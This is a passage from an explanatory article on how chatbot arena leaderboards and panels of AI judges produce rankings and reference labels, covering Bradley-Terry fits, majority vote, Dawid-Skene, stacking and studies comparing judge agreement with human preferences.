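Lee also argues that a fixed set of questions such as MT-Bench makes leads easier to detect because results vary less from prompt to prompt. Variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in the arena, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost every arena prompt has only one vote, so disagreement among voters can't be distinguished from differences between prompts. This probably explains why Lee's estimate of the variance within arena prompts is zero. The size of the leads doesn't support the argument either, since the median model pair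 in MT-Bench had a slightly smaller lead than the median pair in the arena.

These numbers apply to a direct test between two models. A leaderboard can rank them with fewer direct votes because it also uses results against shared opponents. But many of the small leads that developers care about are between versions of the same model, where indirect results are least reliable.

### Different groups, different rankings

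The average also depends on who votes and what they ask. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge replies from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat to 30 prompts on each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It can't be due to different voters either, because GPT-4-Turbo judged all the comparisons.

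In a hypothetical arena with only these two topics, if 90% of the prompts were about Python games, GPT-4 would win about 92% of the time and lead by roughly 430 points. If 90% were about films, it would win about 58% of the time and lead by roughly 50 points. Each score would be correct for its mix of prompts.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that differences between languages and tasks make a single ranking largely uninformative. They fitted one ranking to all the votes in Arena-140k and 388 more to groups of votes that shared a language, a language family, a task, or a combination of these. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families. Grok-4, third overall, came last among 52 models for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

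Some of these movements are probably noise. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models in the ranking. In such small groups, many models appear only once or twice, and the fit can place each winner far above the model it happened to beat. Grok-4 also came out only about two weeks before the data ended, so it can't have had many votes in the less common languages.

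They report that the group rankings predict votes much better than the overall ranking does, but they tested each group's ranking on the same votes used to fit it. A small group's ranking will do well on that test even if the group's pattern is accidental. Random groups of votes produced much less extreme rankings than single languages did, which is better evidence of a real difference if the groups were of similar size. A stronger test would fit each language's ranking to some of its votes and try to predict the rest.

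Two of their other findings are less damaging to the overall ranking than they sound. One is that 72% of the votes with a winner "cancel out", meaning that each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. If F beats G by 64 votes to 36, the 36 votes for G cancel 36 of the votes for F. That is 72 of the 100 votes, yet F is still clearly ahead.

One claim is that Arena's top model has only a 53% chance of beating the model in 50th place, based on a reported gap of 50 points. But on Arena's scale, a 50-point gap means a 57% chance. In Moondra and colleagues' own ranking of Arena-140k, the gap between 1st and 50th place is 268 points, which means a chance of about 82%.

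One proposed alternative to a single ranking is a small set of rankings. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the set gives the actual winner a probability that meets a chosen threshold. Five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking at the same threshold. However, high coverage is too easy to achieve. A ranking with large gaps between models and the same ranking upside down would together cover every vote, because one of the two always favours the winner. The coverage figure therefore doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with different tastes.

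Separate rankings are still reasonable when the groups are large and the differences also appear in new votes. A Hungarian publisher choosing a chatbot for its editors would rather know how models rank on Hungarian prose than how they rank in an average dominated by English.

### The case for the overall ranking

Faults in the Bradley-Terry formula affect the order of the models much less than they affect the odds. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the older log for related models, scores moved by an average of 2.2 points and at most 8. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped places. The correction had little effect on the order because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

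Giving each model a single score could also fail if the votes form cycles, in which model F beats G, G beats H, and H beats F. Bakshi and colleagues tried a more flexible formula that allows for cycles, but it predicted new votes hardly any better than the ordinary one.

Pooling also averages out many disagreements about individual battles. When Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, the first expert and the original voters disagreed on more than a quarter of them, yet both clearly preferred GPT-4-Turbo overall. Similarly, an AI judge can reproduce a ranking of models while disagreeing with many individual votes.

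An average win rate is also a real quantity, as long as it comes with a description of what it averages over. Someone choosing one default chatbot for thousands of people with varied requests needs this kind of average. They should check that the arena's languages, tasks and voters resemble their own closely enough, and find out how the ranking treats ties and style. If those choices suit their purpose, they can use the ranking without deciding who was right in any particular battle.

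### Why the ranking can't label a battle

The ranking can't be used as an answer key, because the higher-ranked model's reply isn't always the correct one. F's 64% chance of beating G is the same in every battle, whatever the two replies contain. If F's reply gives the amount a user should pay as €24.76 and G's gives the correct €23.76, F is still ranked higher.

Labels made this way would also reward a judge for recognising a model's writing rather than for deciding which reply was better. A judge that learned to recognise F's writing and always chose it would get a perfect score on every battle between F and G.

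The labels may not match the majority's preference either. F's 100-point lead could arise if voters are divided on every prompt but most prefer F each time, so that choosing F always agrees with the majority. It could also arise if voters all agree on each prompt, in which case choosing F goes against everyone on 36% of the prompts. More votes on new prompts would measure the lead more precisely but wouldn't show which case is true.

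A ranking for a narrower category would be more relevant but would have the same limitation. F's win rate on birthday poems is an average over many poems, so it doesn't show which of two particular poems people would prefer. A category narrowed to a single prompt usually has only one vote to average.

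## How a panel of AI judges produces a reference label

An arena battle has one human vote, but any number of AI judges can read the same prompt and replies. Researchers can combine a panel's verdicts on a battle into one, the panel consensus, and use it as the reference label. The panel provides repeated measurements of the battle, which a single vote can't. How useful the consensus is depends on whether the judges make different mistakes and, for preferences, on whether there is a correct answer at all.

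### From verdicts to a label

An evaluator usually starts by choosing judges from different model families, partly because a judge may favour its own writing. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers, then compared each model's score for itself with the average from the other judges. On their own set of prompts, the self-scores ranged from 21% below that average to 56% above it. Mixing families reduces this effect, and an evaluator can also leave out any judge that wrote one of the two replies.

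Each judge then sees the battle twice, with the replies in opposite order, as in Han and Kim's study. Suppose five judges read the tenant's two emails:

| Judge | Verdict with A shown first | Verdict with B shown first | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A |
| 3 | A | B | Tie |
| 4 | B | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A |

On a panel of five judges, three pick A, one picks B, and one picks whichever email comes first. The consensus label is A, just as it would be if all five had picked A, so the evaluator should record the split along with the label. A divided panel suggests that the battle is contested, at least among judges.

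Asking one judge the same question a hundred times mostly measures how consistent that judge is, so it is a poor substitute for a panel.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to give each judge one vote and count them. The Marquis de Condorcet made the mathematical case for this in 1785. Suppose that every question has a correct answer, that the judges are equally accurate and right more than half the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. Then the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

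Take five independent judges that are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five judges are right. The majority vote of five mediocre judges is therefore right about 84% of the time, and the majority vote of nine would be right 90% of the time.

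The majority's accuracy depends heavily on how independent the judges are. Five copies of one judge would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. In an intermediate case, suppose that four judges copy the fifth in a random 60% of battles, and all five judge independently in the other 40%. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right in only 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 84%, or about 75%, of battles.

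Unanimity also becomes much weaker evidence. When five judges all agree, they are wrong about 1.4% of the time if they are independent, but 27% of the time in the copying example.

### The effective number of judges

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *K* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, then:

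*K*<sub>eff</sub> = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance *v* and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*, the average of *K* errors has variance *v*(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. *K*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance. With five judges and *r* = 0.6, it is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges hardly helps, since *K*<sub>eff</sub> cannot exceed 1/*r*, about 1.7 here.

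Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine judges from seven families. The main tests used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority verdict as correct. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 effective votes.

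In Kohli's simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other inference datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge, so these results don't quite justify replacing the panel with one judge.

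Still, the majority was wrong on 9.1% of the items where all nine judges agreed, compared with 36.9% of the items where they split.

Choosing judges from different families reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 for judges from the same company to 0.39 for judges from different ones. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.9, because those judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

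Some of these shared errors may not be errors. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine judges that all choose the second label are marked wrong only because they missed a narrow plurality. Kohli acknowledges this, but it can't explain most of the result. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges. They counted as 2.0 on RewardBench, a set of paired replies with a fixed label for the better one.

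Calculating *r* this way requires reference labels. In an arena without them, an evaluator can measure only how strongly the verdicts correlate, and verdicts also correlate when judges are right. If A and B are correct equally often, the verdicts of five independent judges that are each right 89% of the time will have a correlation of 0.6, and their majority will be right about 99% of the time. Five much worse judges that all like long replies could show the same correlation.

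### Dawid-Skene

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, even when some are better than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to correct for this in medical records where several clinicians had given different answers about the same patient. Their method estimates each judge's error rates and the correct labels together, without an answer key.

For battles with two possible verdicts, it works like this:

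1. For each battle *t*, make a first guess at *q*<sub>t</sub>, the probability that the hidden correct label is A. The share of judges that picked A will do.
2. Use these guesses to estimate each judge's error rates. To find how often judge *k* picks A when A is correct, add up *q*<sub>t</sub> over the battles in which *k* picked A, then divide by the sum of *q*<sub>t</sub> over all battles. Do the same for B with 1 − *q*<sub>t</sub>. The average of *q*<sub>t</sub> also gives *π*, the overall share of battles in which A is correct.
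3. Use the error rates to update each battle. Let *L*<sub>A</sub> be the probability of the judges' actual verdicts if A is correct, found by multiplying the individual judges' probabilities, and let *L*<sub>B</sub> be the same for B. Then *q*<sub>t</sub> = *πL*<sub>A</sub> / (*πL*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *π*)*L*<sub>B</sub>).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose the method estimates that judge X is right 90% of the time and judges Y and Z 60% of the time, whichever reply is correct. X picks A, while Y and Z pick B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

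(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

so A has an 80% chance of being correct. In Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, the same rule appears as a weighted vote, in which a judge with accuracy *a* gets the weight ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which makes its reversed verdict as useful as that of a judge that is right 70% of the time.

It may seem odd that anyone could estimate accuracy without knowing the answers. The information comes from how often the judges agree. If two judges make independent mistakes, then:

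2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>2</sub> − 1)

In the example, X agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while Y and Z agree with each other 52% of the time. The left side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes X and 0.04 for Y and Z. It follows that (2*a*<sub>X</sub> − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so *a*<sub>X</sub> is 0.9. (It could also be 0.1, with every judge's accuracy reversed, so the analyst has to assume that most judges do better than chance.)

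Now suppose that Y and Z both favor long replies. Each is still right only 60% of the time, but they agree with each other 80% of the time. The same calculation counts this agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it estimates X's accuracy at 60% and Y's and Z's at 89%. When X picks A and the others pick B, Dawid-Skene would now give A about a 2% chance of being correct. The true chance is 84%, because X is still by far the most accurate judge.

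In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main dataset and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. Neither Dawid-Skene nor weighting judges by their measured accuracy recovered more than 11% of the accuracy the panels lost to correlated errors.

### Judge-aware ranking

A panel can also rank models directly, without first settling each battle. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability parameter, *γ*<sub>k</sub>, for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

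Pr(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*γ*<sub>k</sub>(*β*<sub>i</sub> − *β*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

If two models differ in strength by 0.5, a judge with *γ* = 2 prefers the stronger model's reply 73% of the time, a judge with *γ* = 0.5 prefers it 56% of the time, and a judge with *γ* = 0 prefers it 50% of the time.

The analyst estimates all the strengths and reliabilities together by maximising the same log-likelihood as in the ordinary ranking, but with probabilities from this formula and judges' verdicts in place of votes. On real data, Xu and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each model. Doubling every strength and halving every *γ* would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fix the scale by making the strengths sum to zero and the logarithms of the reliabilities sum to zero.

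The extra parameter matters most for estimating uncertainty. When Xu and colleagues simulated judges of unequal reliability, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals missed the true strengths more often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around estimates that were slightly off.

But reliability here means how consistently a judge's verdicts follow one ranking of the models. A judge that recognised the stronger model's writing and always chose it would get an extremely high *γ*, higher than that of a judge that noticed each time the weaker model got a restaurant bill right. The result is also a ranking, which can't label a particular battle.

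### Stacking

Stacking uses human labels to learn how to combine the judges. In its logistic form, the analyst codes each judge's verdict *v*<sub>k</sub> as 1 for A, 0 for B and ½ for a tie, then fits a regression:

log-odds that the label is A = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>K</sub>*v*<sub>K</sub>

The regression uses the weights that make the human labels most probable. If Y and Z nearly always agree, it can split one judge's weight between them, so their shared weakness doesn't count twice. If the labels are arena votes, the output estimates how often voters choose A when the judges give a similar set of verdicts.

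A regression like this adds up the judges' separate contributions, so it can't represent a judge that is reliable only when another judge dissents. A table with a separate estimate for each combination of verdicts could. But seven judges with three possible verdicts each can produce 2,187 combinations, and an evaluator with a few hundred labels won't see most of them.

### When fitting the combination helps

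In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared these approaches using seven judges, six of them small open models. Their tests include 800 English battles that had a winner, taken from an arena release earlier than Arena-140k. They fitted each combination on some of the labels and tested it on others, repeating this over 30 random splits.

They measured error as the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The table shows the errors when the largest number of labels was used for fitting. The average and the Dawid-Skene column also use some labels to convert the panel's score into a probability.

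| Test | Source of the label | Average of the judges | Dawid-Skene | Logistic stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Fixed label for the better reply | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| LLMBar | Fixed label for the reply that follows the instruction | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.181 |
| Arena votes | One user's vote | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |

Stacking made a large difference only on LLMBar. Some of LLMBar's pairs are adversarial, so the same misleading replies may have fooled several judges. Identifying the judges that weren't fooled would take labels, which stacking uses. Dawid-Skene relies only on agreement among the judges, which could be why it barely improved on the average there.

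On Arena votes, the choice of method hardly mattered. The full table did slightly better than the simpler fitted combinations in three of four comparisons, but none of the four differences was statistically reliable. Across all the benchmarks, which also included human ratings of summaries, the simpler combinations did better in 16 of 20 comparisons.

One possible reason is that there was little left to predict. The fitted combinations matched only about 63% of the Arena votes. If voters split 70 to 30 on every battle, even a predictor that gave the exact vote share for each battle would have an error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, not far below 0.228. With only one vote per battle, Zhu and colleagues can't tell how close their error is to the lowest possible.

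Adding a stronger judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to the six small ones reduced the table's error on Arena votes from 0.242 to 0.231, a bigger gain than stacking achieved over a plain average. An evaluator with a limited budget might do better to pay for a stronger judge than to refine the formula for combining judges.

### Whether to keep the weak judges

Li asks whether an evaluator should keep every judge or only the most accurate ones. All four of Li's benchmarks have answer labels, and the panels range from 38 to 174 judges. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, the five most accurate judges together were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for all 38.

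The order reversed when Li used labelled examples to calibrate the panels' probabilities. Li scored the results by log loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability given to the correct answer. Lower is better, and the full panel scored 0.016 against 0.019 for the top five. Li attributes this to dissent from weak judges, which can mark a difficult item and so improve the stated probability even when it doesn't change the verdict. In theory, an extra judge can't make an ideally calibrated predictor worse, because that judge's vote can always be given zero weight.

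The theory is sound, but the measured losses are hard to believe. Whenever a predictor favours the wrong reply, it gives the right one a probability of at most ½, so its loss on that pair is at least 0.69. A predictor with an average loss of 0.016 can therefore be wrong on at most 2.3% of the pairs. Before calibration, the same panel was wrong on 26% of them, and calibration only rescales the panel's score. One possible explanation is that nearly all the labels had the same value, so the calibrated predictor could be accurate almost regardless of the judges' scores. Showing judges the replies in random order, as Li did, wouldn't prevent this.

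Zhu and colleagues offer milder support for keeping all seven judges. On Arena votes, fitted combinations of all seven had an error of 0.2316, compared with 0.2324 for combinations that could drop judges. This is also compatible with Kohli's results, because Kohli measured how often the panel's verdict was right, and a judge that doesn't improve the verdict can still improve the panel's probability estimate.

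Li limits the recommendation to benchmarks with answer labels. A separate test used preference data, including Arena-140k, but it weighted comparisons by signs of reliability, such as language and fatigue, instead of choosing judges. The best weighting changed the log loss on Arena-140k by only 0.0001.

### The hidden label when there is no right answer

Condorcet's calculation and the Dawid-Skene model both assume that each question has a correct answer. That is reasonable for questions about a patient's medical history or the total on a restaurant bill. But when the question is which of two good birthday poems is better, "right 70% of the time" has no meaning until someone defines what counts as right.

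Dawid-Skene would still produce an answer for the poems. If most of the judges favor rhyme, the hidden label will tend to be the poem that rhymes, and a judge that favors quieter poems will appear to have a high error rate. The hidden label reflects whatever the judges have in common, which could be knowledge, taste or bias. Each judge's estimated accuracy measures how closely its votes match that label.

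*UDA* uses the judges' consensus as a training target. It adjusts how each judge's verdicts change the models' scores, so that the judges' scores move towards the panel's average. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced the spread between judges by as much as 63.4% on average and brought the scores closer to human rankings. But they acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, the consensus becomes a "bias average".

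They also give a simplified proof that moving judges towards their average can't increase the panel's total bias, though it may not reduce it either. Suppose five judges overrate a wordy model by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points. Moving each judge halfway to the average changes these errors to 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The judges now agree more closely, but the total is still 150 points and the consensus is still 30 points too high.

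### Consensus as the object of study

Anthropologists use very similar mathematics for questions whose answers depend on a group's shared beliefs. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in 1986. A researcher asks members of a community the same questions and, without an answer key, estimates both the community's shared answers and how well each person knows them. One of their examples was which illnesses women in Guatemala considered contagious, where an answer could be culturally correct but medically wrong.

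Each person has a competence, *D*, which is the probability of knowing the shared answer. Somebody who doesn't know it guesses. On a question with two options, a person therefore gives the shared answer with probability *a* = *D* + (1 − *D*)/2, so *D* equals 2*a* − 1. The relation between agreement and accuracy from the Dawid-Skene example becomes:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = *D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub>

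The equation is the same, but its interpretation is different. In cultural consensus theory, someone with low competence disagrees with the community but may be right about the disease.

The theory also assumes that the group shares a single set of answers, and this assumption should be checked. If it holds, one underlying factor should account for most of the pattern of agreement between people. A common rule of thumb is that this factor should be at least three times as large as the next. A strong second factor, or people with negative competence, would suggest that the group has more than one set of shared answers.

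An evaluator could run the same check on a panel of AI judges. If the panel passed, its consensus would be a fair description of what those judges collectively prefer. But an anthropologist questions members of the community under study, and AI judges are not members of the voting public, so using their consensus as a stand-in for voters' preferences would need separate evidence from people. Passing the check also would not show that the shared standard is a good one, since judges that all reward length would pass easily.

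### Arena's labels for prompt categories

The "gold" labels that LMArena used to choose a new tagging model also came from a panel, but they identified prompt categories, not preferences. The panel consisted of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4.5.

Two of the four votes were enough for a tag, so an even split counted as a yes. Suppose each model has an independent 50% chance of tagging a borderline prompt as instruction following. Requiring two yes votes would put the prompt in the category 69% of the time, while requiring three would do so only 31% of the time. The right threshold depends on how broad LMArena wants the category to be.

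The threshold also affects how the candidates score. For instruction following, DeepSeek V3, the model LMArena chose, had high precision, meaning most of the prompts it tagged were also in the category under the gold labels. Its recall was lower, meaning it missed a larger share of the prompts that the gold labels put in the category. Requiring three yeses would remove some borderline prompts from the category, which would probably raise the recall of a strict labeller like DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 also comes from the same company as one of the four models used to set the gold labels, so some of its agreement with them could reflect tendencies the two models share.

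Even so, a panel is better suited to this task than to preferences. Most careful readers would agree on whether a prompt asks for mathematics, so agreement between models is decent evidence of the answer. But if the same four models split evenly over the tenant's emails, both emails would win under a rule that accepts two votes.

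## Whether agreement among AI judges tracks people

A panel's consensus can stand in for people's votes only if the judges agree for reasons people share. Five judges that all favour long replies would all choose the longer of the tenant's two emails, even though the tenant preferred the shorter one. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement among judges separately from agreement with people.

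The largest study to do so is *JudgeProfile*, from September 2026. Its 21 judges each compared 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets, including 4,000 pairs from Arena-140k. The judges range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The reference labels record what people preferred in nine of the datasets and what an AI model preferred in two. In the other six, the labels come from a benchmark.

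### What a shared verdict is worth

Two judges that agree with each other often disagree with the label. Leaving out tied labels and the two least reliable judges, the counts in *JudgeProfile* work out as follows:

| Verdicts of two judges on the same pair of replies | Share |
|---|---|
| Both match the label | 57% |
| Both go against the label | 19% |
| The judges pick different replies | 24% |

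When two judges agree, their verdict matches the label 76% of the time, compared with 69% for one judge's verdict. Agreement is informative, but less so than if the judges made independent mistakes. A shared verdict would then match about 84% of the time.

Shared bias is only one possible reason for the shortfall. As with Kohli's panel, the judges may also have misjudged the same hard pairs, or differed from an unusual human choice without being wrong.

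### Same observations, different winners

*JudgeProfile* also looks at why judges disagree. Besides picking a winner, each judge said which of the two replies had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, humour and factual accuracy, without saying whether that was good. Judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of these attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges who picked the same winner.

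The proposed explanation is that judges notice similar things but care about them to different degrees. A regression estimates how much each attribute matters to a judge:

log-odds that the judge picks A = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>87</sub>*d*<sub>87</sub>

Here *d* is 1 if A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The weights *w* describe the judge's priorities.

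Suppose two judges agree that the tenant's email A is more concise and email B is more detailed, and no other quality affects their choices. One judge gives conciseness a weight of 0.8 and detail a weight of 0.2, so its log-odds of picking A are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and it picks A 65% of the time. The other uses weights of 0.3 and 0.5, so its log-odds are −0.2, and it picks A only 45% of the time.

The fitted weights predict a judge's own verdicts about 82% of the time. They are stable when estimated from different halves of the data, and they differ between judges. Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights still differ when every judge's attribute answers are replaced with the majority's, which is good evidence that different priorities explain some of the disagreement.

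The 85.9% is less impressive than it looks, however. It counts an attribute only if both judges gave the same answer when the replies swapped places, which leaves about 22% of the possible comparisons. The judges picked a winner only once, so their choice of winner had no such filter. On matched pairs of replies, the apparent advantage of attributes disappears without it:

| Attribute answers counted | Agreement on the winner | Agreement on attributes |
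|---|---|---|
| Only those that survive swapping the replies | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| First answer only | 76.7% | 76.5% |

The average also depends on which attributes are on the list. Judges that pick different winners agree 96% of the time on which reply is more verbose, which a word count would settle. Level of detail and breadth, where agreement is also above 90%, probably depend on length as well. Across all 21 judges, agreement is only 66.0% on whether the final answer is correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Correctness is among the attributes that matter most to the judges' verdicts, so some of their disagreement about winners comes from disagreement about facts, where at least one judge is wrong, rather than from different priorities.

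### Results on arena votes

*JudgeProfile* also fitted the same regression to reference labels instead of a judge's own verdicts. It kept each judge's attribute answers, fitted new weights on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Mean agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved on average.

The RM-Bench dataset accounts for much of that gain, and it also clearly shows a bias that judges share. In the pairs used here, the correct reply is plain and the wrong one is longer and more heavily formatted. The judges matched 65% of these labels on average, compared with 87% on RewardBench, and four did worse than chance, including Mistral-Small-24B at 30%. A majority vote among judges that do worse than chance would pick the wrong reply more often than one such judge alone.

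With new weights, the average on RM-Bench rose to 94%, but always picking the shorter reply would score about 96%. Excluding RM-Bench lowers the average gain across datasets from 5.49 points to 3.99.

On Arena-140k, where 3,000 votes served for fitting and 1,000 for testing, the mean rose from 60.43% to 63.84%. These are some of the individual results:

| Judge | Votes matched before | Votes matched with new weights |
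|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.5% | 67.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 47.2% | 56.3% |

Twenty of the 21 judges improved, but none got far above two thirds. Kimi-K3, the largest judge, did no better than Gemma-4-31B, which is about a ninetieth of its size. The figures are similar to the 63% that the fitted panels of seven judges reached on an earlier arena release. On a separate set of votes on Arena's "expert" prompts, the new weights raised the average only from 59.6% to 60.2%.

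The better judges can do well on other benchmarks. Gemma-4-31B, for example, matched 92% of the labels on RewardBench. The method can also learn people's preferences when they are easier to predict. It raised the average from 62% to 79% on the human judgments from MT-Bench, where the models differed widely in quality.

Some of the arena votes that the judges missed may have been unpredictable. Others may have depended on who was voting, which the method can't account for because it fits one set of weights for everybody. It makes the same prediction for a tenant who wants a short email and a tenant who wants a thorough one. Since Qwen3.6-27B reached 67.2%, the highest accuracy possible on these votes is probably at least about that, allowing for luck in a test of 1,000 votes with 21 judges, and it could be much higher.

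Judges also disagreed more often on arena replies than on most others. When two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none, they still picked different winners in 18.7% of cases on Arena-140k, compared with an average of 14.5% across all 17 datasets. Only two datasets had a higher rate.

### Seven people and 23 pairs of replies

In *JudgeProfile*, seven people judged 23 pairs of replies, 21 on which the AI judges disagreed and two controls. They picked a winner first, then compared the replies on two or three attributes. On the 21 disputed pairs, two raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time.

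In one case, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. Reply A says it has no sense of time and offers to help set an alarm, while reply B promises the reminder. Every rater found A more open about its limits and B more direct. Three raters preferred A and four preferred B, and the AI judges split 10 to 11. If the chatbot can't send reminders, B's promise is false, and the disagreement is about more than taste.

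The panel's majority picked the same winner as the raters' majority in 13 of the 22 cases where the raters had a majority, only two more than coin flips would give on average. But the way the cases were selected makes it hard for the panel to do well. When 21 judges split 10 to 11, one changed verdict reverses the majority, so there is little consensus to test.

The study shows that people, like AI judges, can agree about what two replies are like and still disagree about which is better. It can't show how common this is, because the researchers picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect. The raters also chose a winner before answering questions about attributes, which may have influenced those answers. Only one of the 23 pairs comes from Arena-140k, and the raters hadn't written any of the prompts.

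### Consensus that people don't share

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement among AI judges, among people, and between the two on the same answers. The data comes not from chatbot arenas but from answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each of 1,182 answers on language quality, on whether it contained hallucinations (invented claims), and on task quality, which the study treats as checkable.

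| What they scored | Correlation between two judges | Between two people | Between a judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two measures, AI judges agree with each other about as much as people do, but agree much less with people. If judges and people were all rating the same quality with some noise, the last column would be close to the other two.

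A standard correction for noise makes the difference easier to interpret. It divides the correlation between judges and people by the square root of the product of the other two:

0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) ≈ 0.58

If individual errors are independent, this estimates the correlation between the average of a very large panel of AI judges and the average of a very large group of people. The correlation would be 1 if the judges and the people shared a standard. The estimate is 0.58 for language, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

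Mukherjee and colleagues gave judges and people equally difficult targets. On task quality, a person predicted the average score of two other people better than a judge did. Comparing the judge's correlation with the average of all three people (0.519) to the correlation between two people (0.474) would give the judge an unfair advantage, because an average is easier to predict than one person's score.

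They class hallucinations as a subjective measure, which is debatable, because whether a claim is invented is a question of fact. If the human raters missed some invented claims, the judges could have been right in some of the cases where the two disagreed.

In another part of the study, which is closer to an arena battle, judges and people chose between two answers to the same medical question, for 2,430 pairs in three languages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.445 among judges and 0.128 between judges and people. There is no figure for agreement among people on these pairs, so noisy human choices could explain some of the gap.

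Mukherjee and colleagues also trained three judges on human ratings of medical answers. The judges began to use the full range of scores, as people do, but their average correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

### Clearer instructions

Unclear instructions are an obvious possible cause of disagreement among judges. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested whether clearer ones would help. They split each scoring guide into separate clauses, found the ones on which five judges disagreed most, and had an AI editor rewrite them. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. Han and Kim used no human labels in this procedure, so they could use them afterwards to test whether the new guides brought the judges into closer agreement with people.

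| Task | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Everyday conversation (USR) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The first column of changes uses Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The second uses a different measure for each task, so its numbers aren't comparable between rows. Only the increase of 0.069 met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. For the same summaries, the uncertainty range for the change in agreement with experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, which is consistent with a small improvement but not a large one.

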